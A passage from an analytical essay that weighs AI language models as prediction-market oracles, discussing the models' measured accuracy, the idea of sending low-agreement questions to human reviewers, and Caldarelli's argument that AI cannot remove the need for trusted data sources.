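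Kota's proposal to pass the harder questions to people has better support. When the three models agreed, their answer was right 88% of the time, and when they split, the majority answer was right 58% of the time. Kota then ranked the questions by agreement and stated confidence. The models answered 97.5% of the top half correctly and 90.1% of the top three-quarters, which implies about 75% for the third quarter. If a person costs $20 per question and is always right, automating that third quarter saves money only when a wrong answer costs less than $80. A prediction market with thousands of dollars at stake should therefore send those questions to people. A laboratory collecting training data could drop them instead, but it would then train on an easier mix of questions.

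These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Kota measured the ranking on the same questions used to propose the rule. The 1,189 questions also came from only 703 separate markets.

The 89.3% accuracy figure comes from Chainlink, which sells oracle services. Kota notes that the test included only markets with more than $100,000 in trading, which tend to get plenty of news coverage. Chainlink also didn't exclude questions whose answers the model might have seen in training. The model's accuracy on obscure new questions could be considerably lower.

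### Whether AI can solve the oracle problem

Caldarelli argues that AI can't solve the oracle problem, although it can flag suspicious prices, rank reporters by their record and extract facts from documents. An AI system still depends on information from outside the blockchain that it can't verify, so using one only changes what has to be trusted. Using several models may not help, because models trained on similar data would probably invent the same answer where information is missing.

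The question about Glen Powell fits this argument well, as does another of Kota's examples, about whether the S&P 500 index had passed a certain level. The models received only old forecasts, and all three answered No although the index had passed it. They had to choose Yes or No. Kota suggests letting them abstain when they have little evidence, as UMA's experimental bot can by answering "too early". This would prevent some wrong answers, but the models would still lack the fact they needed.

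Other errors had nothing to do with the input. One question was whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album, and one model misread it as being about a performer named Star. Better models should make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the accuracy figures for today's AI oracles don't show how much of the problem will remain.

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Kota planted false evidence, so we can learn little from their results about the situation that worries Caldarelli most. In Kota's design all the models read the same articles, so one convincing forgery would reach every voter. But people who read the forgery could be fooled too. Caldarelli's argument therefore gives us good reason not to expect AI to remove the need for trusted sources, but much less reason to prefer human voters.

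The choice of source may matter more than whether a person or a model gives the answer. Kota proposes sending questions about prices to a market database instead of a news search. Somebody would still have to trust the database, but an exchange's record of closing prices is far better evidence of where the S&P 500 stood than a forecast from 2023.
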